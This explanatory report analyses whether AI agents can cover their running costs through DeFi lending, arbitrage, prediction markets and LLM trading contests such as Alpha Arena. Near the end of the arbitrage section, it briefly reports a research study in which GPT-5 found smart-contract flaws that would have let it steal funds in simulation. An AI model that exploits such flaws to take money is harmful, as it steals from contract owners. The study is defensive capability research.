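AURA is a good test case because its developer published its cost per wake cycle. A single developer built it in 45 hours for a programming competition in February 2026. According to the competition entry, Devfolio's *AURA* (2026), the agent earns income by depositing idle USDC in Aave on the Base network and by selling DeFi analysis over x402 for a few cents per question. Every five minutes, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku checks the balances, decides whether to deposit or hold, and logs its reasoning. The larger Claude Sonnet answers the paid questions.

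The builder puts a cycle at about $0.002. There are 288 five-minute cycles in a day:

288 × $0.002 = $0.576 a day, or about $210 a year

K* = $210 / 0.04 = about $5,260

If AURA woke once an hour instead, it would spend about $18 a year and need only $440.

These figures cover only the model calls in the wake cycle. AURA also needs a server, and its deposits and withdrawals use gas. The entry doesn't give a price for either, but adding the $30 a month that Kai pays for a server brings the yearly cost to $570. The table repeats the calculation at several rates.

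| Yield | K*, five-minute cycles | K*, hourly cycles | K*, five-minute cycles plus server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (assumed) | $5,260 | $440 | $14,260 |
| 3.03% (Aave, end of November) | $6,940 | $580 | $18,820 |
| 3.54% (Aave, yearly average) | $5,940 | $490 | $16,110 |
| 7.32% (Fluid, 30 days) | $2,870 | $240 | $7,790 |

Waking the agent less often cuts the inference bill by more than 90%, but with server costs included, the break-even capital at 4% falls only from $14,260 to about $9,440. At Aave's 3.03%, the two agents in the earlier worked example would need about $16,800 with GPT-6 Luna and $182,500 with Claude Fable 5.2 to break even. The choice of rate matters just as much. A builder who used the midnight figure of 12.67% would conclude that AURA's cycles need $1,660, less than a third of what they need at the yearly average.

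Because the yield changes, an agent can also start or stop covering its own costs without changing what it does. On Aave's Base market, where AURA lends, the yield averaged 3.10% over the 30 days to 1 May 2025 and 5.49% over the 30 days to 1 October, according to Aavescan. At those rates, a $5,000 deposit would earn $155 or $275 a year, and only the higher amount would cover AURA's inference costs.

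Agents with very small deposits have little reason to lend. Volner, in *How an AI Agent Earned Its First Crypto*, describes an agent that started with $50 and decided that about $1.50 a year in interest wasn't worth pursuing. It looked for paid work instead but, despite the article's title, had not yet earned anything. Elif, an agent with a $25 wallet on the Solana network, tried to lend through the protocol Kamino. Its first deposit failed, apparently because the vault had almost no idle tokens, and its second failed when Kamino's software required 16 million SOL in storage rent. Elif settled for a staking token, which pays a return for helping to secure the network. At 7.8% on $18, that return is about $1.40 a year. Both stories are builders' anecdotes told in the agents' voices, but any agent with a balance that small would earn similarly little at these rates.

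### What happened to AURA

The entry calls AURA a live proof of concept that an AI agent can cover its own bills. AURA's dashboard, which compared revenue with cost, read "DEFICIT". The builder said that interest alone was not enough and that the agent needed real customers for its analysis. The entry doesn't give the size of the deposit or the deficit.

The paid questions were meant to close the gap, but at first they may have widened it. AURA has to quote a price before it runs the model, so its code estimates the cost of each answer. The builder reports two margins from this first version. In one, revenue was 0.67 times the cost of answering, a loss of 33 cents on every dollar spent, which AURA would have had to cover from its interest. In the other, revenue was 1.03 times the cost, or roughly break-even.

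The estimate included the instructions and the customer's question but left out much of what the model has to read. Descriptions of AURA's two tools added about 400 tokens to each request. A single tool call also meant sending the earlier context again, which raised the input to about 1.7 times its original size. A tool that looked up yields could return another 500 tokens of data for the model to read before it answered. The builder missed these overheads despite watching costs closely, and they make up most of the bill in the worked example of a wake cycle.

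The builder then added all three to the estimate, allowed for longer answers, halved the tool's default number of results, and raised the minimum price from two cents to three. Using the new formula, the builder projects that revenue will be 2.2 to 3 times the cost of each answer, but doesn't report any sales at the new prices.

The forecast is open to some doubt. If the loss-making question sold at the old two-cent minimum, it cost about three cents to answer ($0.02 / 0.67), so it would only break even at the new minimum. A margin of 2.2 would require the new formula to set a price above six cents, or the shorter tool results to make the question much cheaper to answer.

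If the forecast is right anyway and each question sells for three cents, AURA keeps 1.6 to 2 cents per question after paying for the answer. It then needs to sell 29 to 36 questions a day to cover its $0.576 of daily wake cycles without any interest income. That is not many for a useful service, but the entry mentions no outside customers. The only purchases it describes are the builder's own tests, which failed at first because the buyer and seller used the same wallet.

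The builder doesn't appear to have published any later results. AURA is still more informative than most projects of its kind, because its builder reported a deficit and a pricing error in a competition entry, despite the incentive to omit them. The estimate of $0.002 per cycle may be too low, because the entry doesn't show how the builder arrived at it and the wake cycle also uses tools. If the estimate leaves out the same overheads and the true cost is twice as high, the break-even capital also doubles.

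Another competition project, Chainlink's *Agent Treasury*, proposes to keep the deposit intact by borrowing against it. The agent deposits USDC on Aave and borrows USDC to pay its bills, up to $200 a day, after its owner approves each plan. The project reports six such payments but no profit. Borrowing can't make up for missing income, and here it costs more than withdrawing the money. In late January 2026, depositors on Aave's Base market earned 4.06% while borrowers paid 5.39%. At those rates, borrowing a dollar costs an agent over five cents a year, compared with about four cents in lost interest if it withdraws the dollar instead. The agent also has to repay what it borrows.

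### What the model adds

A deposit of $5,260 lent at 4% would earn AURA about $210 a year, enough to pay for its wake cycles. Leaving aside the cost of the server, AURA would then meet the break-even condition and count as self-funding. But the owner could lend the same money without an agent and keep the $210, so in effect the owner pays the inference bill by giving up the interest.

So the fair comparison for a lending agent is with a passive benchmark, meaning what the same capital would have earned if someone had simply deposited it and left it there. The agent has to earn enough above that benchmark to cover its cost:

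Capital needed = yearly operating cost / (agent's yield − passive yield)

If AURA's decisions added one percentage point to its return, it would need about $21,000 in capital ($210 / 0.01) for that gain to cover its costs, four times its break-even capital at 4%. With the server included, it would need $57,000.

AURA seems unlikely to gain even one point, because it lends on a single protocol and chooses only between depositing and holding. Holding earns nothing, so the best it can do is match a plain deposit. Its model can help only by depositing new income promptly, which is worth very little. At 4%, a dollar left idle for a day loses about a hundredth of a cent in interest, while a cycle costs a fifth of a cent. At least $18 would have to be waiting before one cycle a day paid for itself. As with Basileus's balance checks, ordinary code could make these deposits without a model.

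An agent that can choose between protocols can earn more. From July to September, Fluid paid 4.93% and Aave 3.41%, a gap of 1.52 points. On $5,000, that is worth $76 a year, or 21 cents a day, well below the 57.6 cents that AURA's cycles cost. An owner could also have earned all of the extra yield without an agent, by moving the money to Fluid once in July and leaving it there. The extra yield carried some risk. EconoTimes notes that when a few large borrowers account for much of the demand, depositors are more exposed to a fall in rates if those borrowers leave.

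A model is easiest to justify in an agent that runs only occasionally. At AURA's cost per cycle, a daily check costs 73 cents a year, which an extra percentage point of annual yield on $73 would cover. The server would then be the main expense, unless the agent can share one that is already running. However, a fixed rule can also check rates once a day without a model.

Some consumer products already use such rules. Aave Labs opened its savings app to the public in November 2026, after early users had deposited more than $63 million, according to The Block's *Aave Labs publicly launches savings app as balances top $63 million* (2026). The app uses preset rules, not a language model, to spread deposits across Aave's markets. Verified users get a variable base rate of 6% for 90 days on up to $100,000. This introductory rate is weak evidence of what preset rules earn in the long run, but while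 it lasts, an agent that moves its owner's savings around has to beat it.

### Agents that move deposits

Several companies sell agents that look for the best yield. Giza makes the largest claims. Its agents have reportedly carried out a million transactions for 10,000 active users and been twice as profitable as static strategies. Schmiedl objects in *Evaluating Opportunities & Risks of AI Agents in On-Chain Yield Generation* that Giza has not disclosed its benchmark, the period measured, or any measure of risk, such as the largest fall in the value of deposits. No third party has verified the result.

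"Twice as profitable" means little without a benchmark. If the benchmark is a 3.5% yield, doubling it adds 3.5 percentage points, which would pay for AURA's cycles on a deposit of about $6,000. If it is the 0.8% that a half-empty pool pays, doubling it adds only 0.8 points, and an owner could earn more by choosing a busier pool. The period also matters, because returns on Fluid in one good month can differ greatly from those over a year. A pool may also pay more because it accepts weaker collateral, in which case the extra yield compensates lenders for the risk of future losses.

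Unlike a lone agent, a service like Giza's can spread the cost of a decision over all its users. If 10,000 people each deposited $500, the service would manage $5 million, and even the Fable agent's yearly bill of $5,530 would be about 0.1% of that. An uplift of a fraction of a percentage point could then be enough to cover the bill.

Large deposits, however, lower the rate they earn. In Aavescan's simulation for Aave's Base market in January 2026, a $25 million deposit lowers the supply rate from 4.06% to 3.58%, and a $100 million deposit lowers it to 2.56%. The same deposits would lower rates more in smaller pools. If many agents follow the same signal to the same pool, their combined deposits remove much of the extra yield.

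There is less information on what such a service does for one user. *I Let an AI Manage My Stablecoins*, from the newsletter The Renegades, describes a week with YieldSeeker, an agent that moves USDC between protocols on Base. The author deposited $10, and the agent put it in a vault (a contract that pools deposits and invests them) with a quoted yield of 18.24%. The agent reviewed that choice every day and kept the money there. Its initial choice of vault may have increased the author's earnings, but the daily reviews added nothing that week, because someone who had picked the same vault on the first day would have earned the same.

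The reported balance of $10.51 is also odd, because $10 earning 18.24% a year gains only three and a half cents in a week. A gain of 51 cents would take more than three months, so the balance must reflect either a longer period or money from another source. The author mentions that YieldSeeker had no public audit and no clear explanation of how it models risk. The author also offers readers a referral code.

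Openly declared agents do not seem to be attracting much money. On 6 December 2026, ASPERN's *Yields by asset*, a page of live data on DeFi vaults, counted 2,422 vaults that their operators had declared to be run by software, or that were on a platform built for such vaults. Together they held $627,500, an average of about $260. Another 362 vaults, whose operators had made no such declaration but which showed signs of automated trading, held $3.89 billion. ASPERN's categories don't separate language models from fixed rules, and many of these vaults do things other than lending. But at 4%, $260 earns about $10 a year, which would not pay for AURA's model calls even if it ran only once an hour.

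## Income from arbitrage

Arbitrage, unlike lending, can work with almost no capital. An agent that buys ether in one pool and sells it for more in another can borrow the money for the trade and repay it within the same transaction. But only the first trader to close a price gap profits from it, and much of the gain goes to whoever decides which trader goes first. Specialist firms and fixed-rule programs have earned millions of dollars from arbitrage. There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent making a profit from it after all its costs.

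### What a price gap is worth

The most common exchange pools keep the product of their two token balances constant, apart from fees (x · y = k). Suppose pool A holds 100 ether and 200,000 USDC, so that ether costs $2,000 there. Pool B holds 100 ether and 204,000 USDC, which makes the price $2,040. Each pool charges 0.3%, so only 99.7% of what a trader pays in counts towards the swap. For a trader who buys q ether from A and sells it to B:

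Cost in A = 200,000q / (0.997 × (100 − q))

Proceeds in B = 204,000 × 0.997q / (100 + 0.997q)

The prices differ by $40 per ether, but a trader who moves a whole ether loses $12.48. Buying raises the price in A and selling lowers it in B, so the gap closes as the trade grows. The best trade stops when the last sliver of ether costs as much in A as it fetches in B:

q = 100 × (r − 1) / (r + 0.997), where r = 0.997 × √(2,040 / 2,000) = 1.00692

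This gives q = 0.345 ether. The trader pays $694.47, receives $699.28 and gains **$4.81**. At the original prices and without fees, the same trade would have gained $13.80. Fees reduce that by $4.18, and the trade's own effect on the two prices reduces it by another $4.81.

If both pools were a hundred times larger, the same 2% gap would be worth $481. The gain also depends heavily on the size of the gap, because a trade has to cover both pools' fees before it earns anything. At the original pool sizes, a 1% gap is worth only 39 cents, and a gap below about 0.6% is worth nothing.

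### From gross gain to net profit

The $4.81 is a gross gain, and an agent that spots it may not get it. Searchers, who run software that hunts for such gaps, send competing transactions, and usually only one of them succeeds. On average, an attempt earns:

Expected profit per attempt = p × (G − bid) − gas − inference

Here p is the chance of winning, G is the gross gain, and the bid is what the winner pays for priority over other traders. The agent pays for gas and inference whether it wins or loses. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), a study of BNB Chain, similarly calculates the profit from completed arbitrages as the gross gain minus the share passed on and gas. That calculation omits p because the trades have already succeeded.

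Suppose the agent bids $2.40, wins one time in ten and pays two cents in gas per attempt. Before inference, it earns 0.1 × ($4.81 − $2.40) − $0.02, or about 22 cents per attempt. A wake cycle on GPT-6 Luna, which costs 0.7 cents in the earlier worked example, would leave a profit of about 21 cents. A cycle on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 58 cents and would leave a loss of 36 cents. If rivals push the winning bid up to $4.60, the agent earns a tenth of a cent before inference, which is less than the cost of a Luna cycle.

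Rival searchers have a reason to push up the payment to the block builder. On Ethereum, block builders are companies that assemble the blocks and choose the order of transactions. If one searcher offers a block builder $2 for the trade above, a second searcher who has seen the same gap would do better to offer $2.10 than to lose. The bidding can continue until the winner keeps only a few cents. A searcher keeps more by finding gaps that others miss or by having lower costs. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) models the extreme case, in which new searchers keep entering until the expected profit is zero.

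On networks such as Base, a computer called a sequencer orders the transactions. Its share of the arbitrage gain depends partly on how often it produces blocks. In a model from *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026), searchers bid a percentage of the gain, and the sequencer's share s follows s / (1 − s) = λ / B, where λ measures how quickly the searchers' transactions arrive and B is the number of blocks per unit of time. If the sequencer gets 60% and blocks then become ten times as frequent, its share falls to 13%, because the faster searcher has often won before a rival's bid arrives.

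Earning money on fast networks is still not easy, because searchers there compete on speed instead. *When Priority Fails* (2025) examined failed trades on five layer-2 networks, which settle on Ethereum, as Base does. Bots rarely paid for priority, and on the fastest networks their failed transactions clustered at the very start of blocks, as one would expect if they were racing. Paying doesn't guarantee success either. Arbitrum sells access to an express lane, but *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) found that 30% of the 48.5 million transactions sent through it still failed.

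### What flash loans change

A flash loan is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't need collateral or the borrower's identity. Some exchange pools offer much the same thing by paying out their side of a swap before the trader pays in.

In one trade that Wu and Öz traced on Base, a pool sent a bot about 383 USDC before the bot had paid anything. The bot sold the USDC in a second pool for 0.1280325 ether, paid the first pool the 0.128 ether it owed, and kept 0.0000325 ether, or about ten cents.

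With a flash loan, the agent in the earlier example would not need to hold $694. Every other searcher could use one too, so the agent would gain no advantage over them, and having more potential bidders may reduce the winner's profit. The agent would still need some money for gas on failed attempts.

Flash loans work only when both halves of the trade fit into one transaction on one blockchain. To trade between two blockchains, a trader must already hold tokens on both or wait to transfer them. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) cites a study of 242,535 arbitrages between blockchains, which settled in 9 seconds when the trader already held tokens on both and 242 seconds when the trader had to transfer them.

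### What the large searchers keep

The most detailed figures on searchers' margins come from arbitrage between decentralised pools and centralised exchanges such as Binance, which match orders on their own computers. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied 19 large searchers on Ethereum from August 2023 to March 2025 in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*. Because only the pool half of each trade appears on the blockchain, they estimated the other half from Binance prices at the moment after each block when that searcher's trades were typically worth most.

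By this estimate, the 19 searchers took in $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades. They paid about $144 million (61%) of that to block builders, which left them an average of $12.50 per trade. The largest searchers kept far less than that on a typical trade. The table shows six of the 19. Wintermute and SCP are real names, and the researchers assigned labels to the rest.

| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to block builders | Kept | Median kept per trade |
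|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | $1.65 |
| SCP | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | $0.86 |
| Kayle | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | $1.15 |
| Shen | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | $3.77 |
| Maokai | $4.4m | $1.1m | $3.3m | $35.13 |
| Graves | $0.17m | $0.35m | −$0.18m | −$19.34 |

The amounts kept are probably too high for most searchers, because the estimate leaves out the cost of staff and servers and the effect of a searcher's own trades on the Binance price. For some searchers the amounts may be too low, because block builders may privately refund part of what they receive. SCP belongs to the same business as the block builder beaverbuild, which made $66.7 million from building blocks over the period, about six times what SCP kept from its trades in those blocks. SCP's high bids were therefore partly payments to its own business, whereas an independent agent bidding the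 same amount would lose the money.

Smaller searchers often had better margins. Maokai, which did much of its business in less widely traded tokens, kept about 70% of its revenue on a typical trade. A small agent might find a similar niche, but these niches seem to have been shrinking. The number of active major searchers fell from 23 to 11 by early 2025, when the top three took about 90% of the revenue.

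An agent would also have trouble trading on the same terms. It needs an exchange account in the name of an identified customer, and money both on the exchange and on the blockchain. Wu and colleagues assume that searchers pay Binance's lowest fee, 0.01725%, which is reserved for its highest tier of customers. Searchers who deal mainly in major tokens gross less than 0.2% on nearly nine trades in ten. On a trade the size of the earlier example, 0.2% is $1.40, before the block builder takes its share.

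### Failed attempts on cheap networks

Low gas fees on layer-2 networks may help a small agent, but these networks keep pending transactions private. By the time a searcher can see a new price gap, someone else may already have closed it. Many searchers therefore send transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. Each transaction checks prices in dozens of pools and trades only if it finds a gap.

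*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) measured how often arbitrage bots' transactions ended in a trade, using data from August 2023 to May 2025. On Ethereum itself, 95.8% did, because bot operators there usually work out the trade in advance and can have it left out of the block if it fails. The share was 52.6% on Arbitrum, 12% on Optimism and 6.3% on Base. For the ten bots on Base that used the most gas, it was 0.58%.

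Wu and Öz counted 21.4 million successful arbitrages on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 985.6 million failed attempts by the same bots. They grouped the bots by search method. The dollar figures below assume $3,000 per ether, and the costs include gas spent on failed attempts.

| How the bot searches | Successes | Failures per success | Average gas cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
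| Chooses the trade before sending it | 7.67m | 3 | $0.29 |
| Rechecks only the pools it will use | 8.83m | 3 | $0.14 |
| Scans many pools on arrival | 4.87m | 192 | $0.76 |

The average bot in the last group succeeded in 4.58% of its attempts, much higher than the overall rate of one in 193. The rates differ because the bots that send the most transactions fail the most often, and an average over bots gives them no extra weight. The number of attempts per success is more useful to an agent's owner because it reflects the failures the agent pays for.

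*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, by Flashbots, a research company that works on transaction ordering, gives a single example from Base. A bot made $0.12 on an arbitrage and paid $0.02 in fees, but it failed about 350 times for each success and used about 132 million gas in the process. Solmaz and colleagues found that such bots paid a median of 0.0047 billionths of an ether per unit of gas on Base in early 2025. At that price, the gas would cost about 0.0006 ether, or more than a dollar even with ether at $2,000. A bot paying this much would need some much larger wins to break even.

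In the same example, using a language model for each attempt would lose money. At Luna's $0.00725 per cycle, 351 attempts would cost $2.54 in inference, about 21 times the gross gain.

The bots that scan for trades when their transactions reach the blockchain are certainly fixed-rule programs, because a smart contract decides whether to trade. Solmaz and colleagues found one on Optimism that had sent the same instructions almost eight million times. The other bots' software runs on private servers, so researchers can't tell from the blockchain how it chooses trades or who wrote it. None of these studies identifies a language model as the trader.

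### Arbitrage on prediction markets

Polymarket, a large prediction market on the Polygon blockchain, offers a simpler kind of arbitrage. A "yes" share and a "no" share in the same question together pay $1, so anyone who buys the pair for 97 cents gains three cents whatever happens. The same applies to buying a "yes" share in every outcome of a set when exactly one of them must occur.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders made $39.6 million from such combinations between April 2024 and April 2025. The most successful account made $2.01 million from 4,049 transactions, an average of almost $500 each. The paper describes the biggest accounts as "bot-like" because they traded so often. Such frequent trading is evidence that the accounts were automated, but not that they used a language model. The researchers themselves used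 language models to find questions with logically linked answers.

The $39.6 million is a generous estimate because Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases that an account made within about an hour of each other. A trader who bought "yes" at 40 cents and, after some news, bought "no" at 50 cents would count as having made ten cents from arbitrage, even though between the two purchases the trader held an ordinary bet that could have lost money.

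In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used much stricter criteria and found $291,424 in arbitrage income for the same period, less than 1% of the earlier figure. They excluded "yes" and "no" pairs within one question, because Polymarket shows the same orders from both sides and any price gap is probably an error in the data feed. For questions with several outcomes, they counted only cases where a trader assembled a complete set within ten minutes or used Polymarket's conversion tool soon after buying the shares.

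In a race between A, B and C, a "no" share on A and a "no" share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. $1 in cash plus a "yes" share on C pays the same, and the tool swaps one for the other. A trader who buys the two "no" shares for $1.30 in total, converts them and sells the "yes" share for 33 cents makes three cents without waiting for the result.

The median profit on these conversions was about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues think growing competition is a likely cause, though the mix of markets also changed. At a profit of 8 cents per successful conversion, a Luna cycle would cost about a tenth of the profit, and a Fable cycle would cost seven times the profit.

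The gaps also close quickly. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded prices for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found only seven usable gaps within single questions, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. With at most $100 per gap, the total gain was $210, most of it from one game. If Gebele and colleagues are right about such pairs, these seven may partly be errors in the feed. Another 290 gaps, between the markets on the winner and the winning margin, lasted a median of 16 seconds and had a median return of about 1%. But in 77% of cases, the average amount on offer was under 15 shares, and 15 shares would earn about 15 cents at that return.

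Some gaps last long enough for a slow agent to use. Gebele and colleagues observed 624 gaps in spring 2026, and 366 of them stayed open for at least 50 minutes. Almost all the gaps in their sample were of the kind that Polymarket's tool can't convert, so a trader has to buy a complete set and hold it until the event is decided. Traders who did this in earlier data made $28,644 from 5,923 sets, or about $4.84 per set. That total is small even if one agent takes all of it, and holding the sets locks up money that could have earned interest.

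### Can a language model compete?

Base publishes a partial block every 200 milliseconds, and Arbitrum produces a block about every 250. If a model takes three seconds to answer, Base publishes 15 partial blocks in that time, and each gives a program that reacts in milliseconds a chance to take the trade first. The example agent from earlier would be slower still, because it calls its model five times per cycle.

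Even a model that answers within Ethereum's 12-second block time is at a disadvantage, because a fast searcher can wait for the latest Binance price before bidding, while the model has to work from a price several seconds old. Speed also matters after the trade. Wu and colleagues estimate that SCP makes its offsetting trade on the centralised exchange about half a second after the block, and Wintermute about a second and a half after.

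The model may not need to make the trades itself. It could write a fast trading program, watch the results and fix the program when it stops working. This is a good way to reduce inference costs. A daily review by Fable at 58 cents would cost $212 a year, which six trades a day would cover if each earned ten cents net.

*EVAGE* (2026) tests part of this idea. Its agents write the code for several kinds of trading bot, including arbitrage bots, but don't trade themselves. The system then replays old blocks on a private copy of the blockchain and calculates what each bot would have earned after transaction fees. This can show that the code finds real price gaps and trades them correctly. But the rivals in an old block can't respond, whereas in a live market they might bid more or arrive first. The replay therefore provides little evidence about p or the bid needed to win, and whether a searcher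 makes money depends on both.

The case for using a model to maintain the trading program is somewhat stronger, because the rules on these networks keep changing. When Base introduced 200-millisecond partial blocks in July 2025, bots that scanned many pools became too slow. Wu and Öz counted 778 of them in the four weeks before the change, and only 37 were still working that way in the four weeks after. Those 37 had cut the number of prices they typically read before a trade from 39 to 12. The drop may overstate the effect of the change, since the number of such bots was already falling and searchers often move to new contracts. Base then raised its minimum fee five times between December 2025 and February 2026, which drove out more of the bots that made many attempts for small gains. An agent that rewrites its code within hours of such a change could have an advantage over a hobbyist who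 takes a week.

New tokens create a similar opening. Two launches on Base in September 2025 created trading routes that established searchers had not yet added to their programs, and 504 scanning bots were active over the following four weeks. All but 40 appeared only within those weeks. The episode shows that newcomers can enter the market for a while, but Wu and Öz don't report how many made a profit.

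Even a well-maintained program faces the same competition as any other searcher's. Wintermute can also use a language model to write code, and it already has capital, exchange accounts and its own block builder. Language models make programming cheaper for everyone, which is likely to bring more bids for the same price gaps.

No live trading record seems to show whether an AI agent can cover its running costs through arbitrage, so anyone building an agent to do this has no published success to copy. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* treats AI agents as arbitrage traders and includes their gas and transfer costs, but it is a theoretical model. The lack of a documented success is only moderate evidence that none exists, because a profitable searcher has good reason to stay quiet and an AI-written bot looks like any other on the blockchain.

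One of the few results that compare an agent's on-chain takings with the cost of running its model concerns theft. In a December 2025 study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, GPT-5 found two flaws in smart contracts that would have let it steal $3,694, at a cost of about $3,476 in model calls. That is a surplus of $218, or $109 per flaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. The thefts were simulated.

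## Income from trading on a language model's judgement

A language model that is too slow for arbitrage may still be fast enough to bet on where a price will be in a few hours. These bets are profitable if the model's forecasts beat the market price by more than the cost of acting on them. In public tests with real money, most models have made a loss, even though their results don't seem to include the cost of inference. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research available up to the end of August 2026 and found no general AI method with a proven record of lasting returns after costs.

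### One decision, step by step

The most detailed public record of a single trade comes from Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Nof1 is a research lab that runs a trading contest called Alpha Arena. On 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures. The trade went as follows:

1. The agent's code sent the model recent prices, trading volumes and funding rates for six cryptocurrencies, together with the account's balance and open positions. Bitcoin stood at $107,982.50.
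2. The model chose to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage. It set a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361, where the position would close to limit the loss.
3. The order went through at $108,026, or $43.50 per bitcoin more than the price in the prompt. The market may have moved while the model was working, or the order may have pushed the price up.
4. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the code consulted the model 443 times, and each time the model kept the position.
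5. Bitcoin reached the target, and the position closed automatically.

The account put down $3,350 of margin for a position worth about $67,000. Nof1 doesn't itemise the costs, so the fees and funding below are estimates. They assume a fee of 0.045% for each side of the trade, hourly funding at the rates shown in the prompts, and an exit at exactly the target price.

| | |
|---|---|
| Gain from the price in the prompt to the target | $1,871 |
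| Worse price at entry | −$27 |
| Trading fees | −$61 |
| Funding | −$11 |
| **Left before inference** | **$1,772** |

Costs were only about 5% of the gain because bitcoin rose by almost 3%. If it had risen by 0.1%, the same trade would have gained $67 and cost about $99. Exchanges charge fees on the whole position, so opening and closing this one cost 1.8% of the margin.

Leverage also left little room for error, since Hyperliquid would have liquidated the position at $103,972, only 3.8% below the entry price. Shortly before the exit, the account held three positions worth $91,000 in total, more than seven times its value. The account was up 23% then, but by the end of the contest two weeks later it had lost more than 30% of its starting money.

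Small details of the prompt can also change a decision. Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, despite a note explaining the order, and so mistook rising prices for falling ones.

### How frequent trading uses up a small gain

Suppose that a trade gains or loses a fraction *m* of the position, the model is right with probability *p*, and opening and closing the position cost a fraction *c*. The average result per trade is:

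(2p − 1) × m − c

The agent breaks even when p = 1/2 + c / (2m). With a fee of 0.045% per side, *c* is 0.09%. Prices tend to move further over longer periods, roughly in proportion to the square root of time, so the fee matters less the longer the agent holds. If a typical move is 0.5% in an hour, the model needs to be right this often:

| Holding time | Typical move | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
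| 5 minutes | 0.14% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1 day | 2.4% | 52% |

A model that is right 55% of the time and trades $10,000 positions for 30 days would lose **$1,200** if it made ten one-hour trades a day, because it would gain $1,500 before fees and pay $2,700 in fees. With the same accuracy, it would earn about **$465** if it made a single one-day trade each day, because it would gain about $735 before fees and pay $270 in fees.

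Nof1 ran into this problem in early runs before its contest, when the agents took quick, tiny gains that fees erased. Nof1 changed the prompt to ask for fewer, larger positions with a written exit plan, and it introduced leverage. Leverage makes each trade larger relative to the inference bill, but it can't fix the fee problem, because fees grow with the position just as gains do. It also means that a smaller price move against the position triggers liquidation.

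*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a larger group of agents on Hyperliquid. Positions that the agents closed within an hour had a median return of −0.15%, compared with +0.23% for those they held for more than a day. Stop-loss orders may explain some of that gap, since they close losing positions early and leave winning ones open.

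### Alpha Arena

Season 1 of Alpha Arena ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. They all had the same prompt, received no news and could use leverage of up to 20 times. The results below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and from balances that Nof1's founder shared, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

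| Model | Return (Sina) | Closing balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | −45.30% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $4,126 |

The sources agree on the two winners but differ on the size of the losses and on whether Grok or Gemini came fourth. By either count, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their $60,000.

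DeepSeek's profit depended heavily on when it was measured. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point but finished only $489 ahead.

Qwen made 43 trades and Gemini 238. Sina attributes Gemini's losses both to the cost of constant trading and to wrong guesses about price direction. If each trade opened and closed a $10,000 position at a total cost of 0.09%, Gemini paid about $2,140 in fees over the 17 days. On that assumption, about $3,500 of the $5,671 loss Sina reports had other causes, so trading less often would not have been enough to make Gemini profitable.

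Season 1.5 began in November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks on the platform trade.xyz. Each model had $10,000 in each of four contests: one with basic rules, one with strict limits on losses, one in which models could see their rivals' results, and one with high leverage. The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their $320,000, and only six made a profit, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

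Grok 4.20 won, gaining 34.59% in the contest with visible rivals and 12.11% across all four contests. ForkLog reports that Grok made money in every contest, so the other seven models had two profitable accounts out of 28 between them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came second and third. Trading continued afterwards, and by 8 December only Grok was still in profit.

The top three models in Season 1.5 were newer versions of the three that had lost the most in Season 1. Qwen, which won Season 1, was not among them. In the contest with visible rivals, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok made 158. If each trade had been for $10,000 at a fee of 0.045%, Qwen would have paid almost $6,400 in fees and Grok about $710.

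By late November 2026, Season 2 had not started. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to focus on a model of its own, with web search and more time to reason. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need an elaborate system around them. Nof1 plans to sell such a system, which gives him a commercial reason to think this, but the results of his own contest also support it.

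Alpha Arena is not unusual in this respect. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models, and Business Standard reports that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A builder who cites a contest's winner can therefore nearly always report a profit. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund, with access to private research and faster trading, which a small self-funding agent lacks.

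### LI.FI's week of trading

In 2026 LI.FI, a company that routes trades between blockchains, gave five models $1,000 each for seven days. Every 30 minutes, each agent could swap tokens on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base or Solana. It had no leverage to manage, since it bought the tokens themselves. LI.FI's *We let 5 LLMs trade crypto autonomously, and the result shocked us* reports these results:

| Model | Trades completed | Result |
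|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 or more | First, with more than +3.81% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 of 93 attempts | +3.81% |
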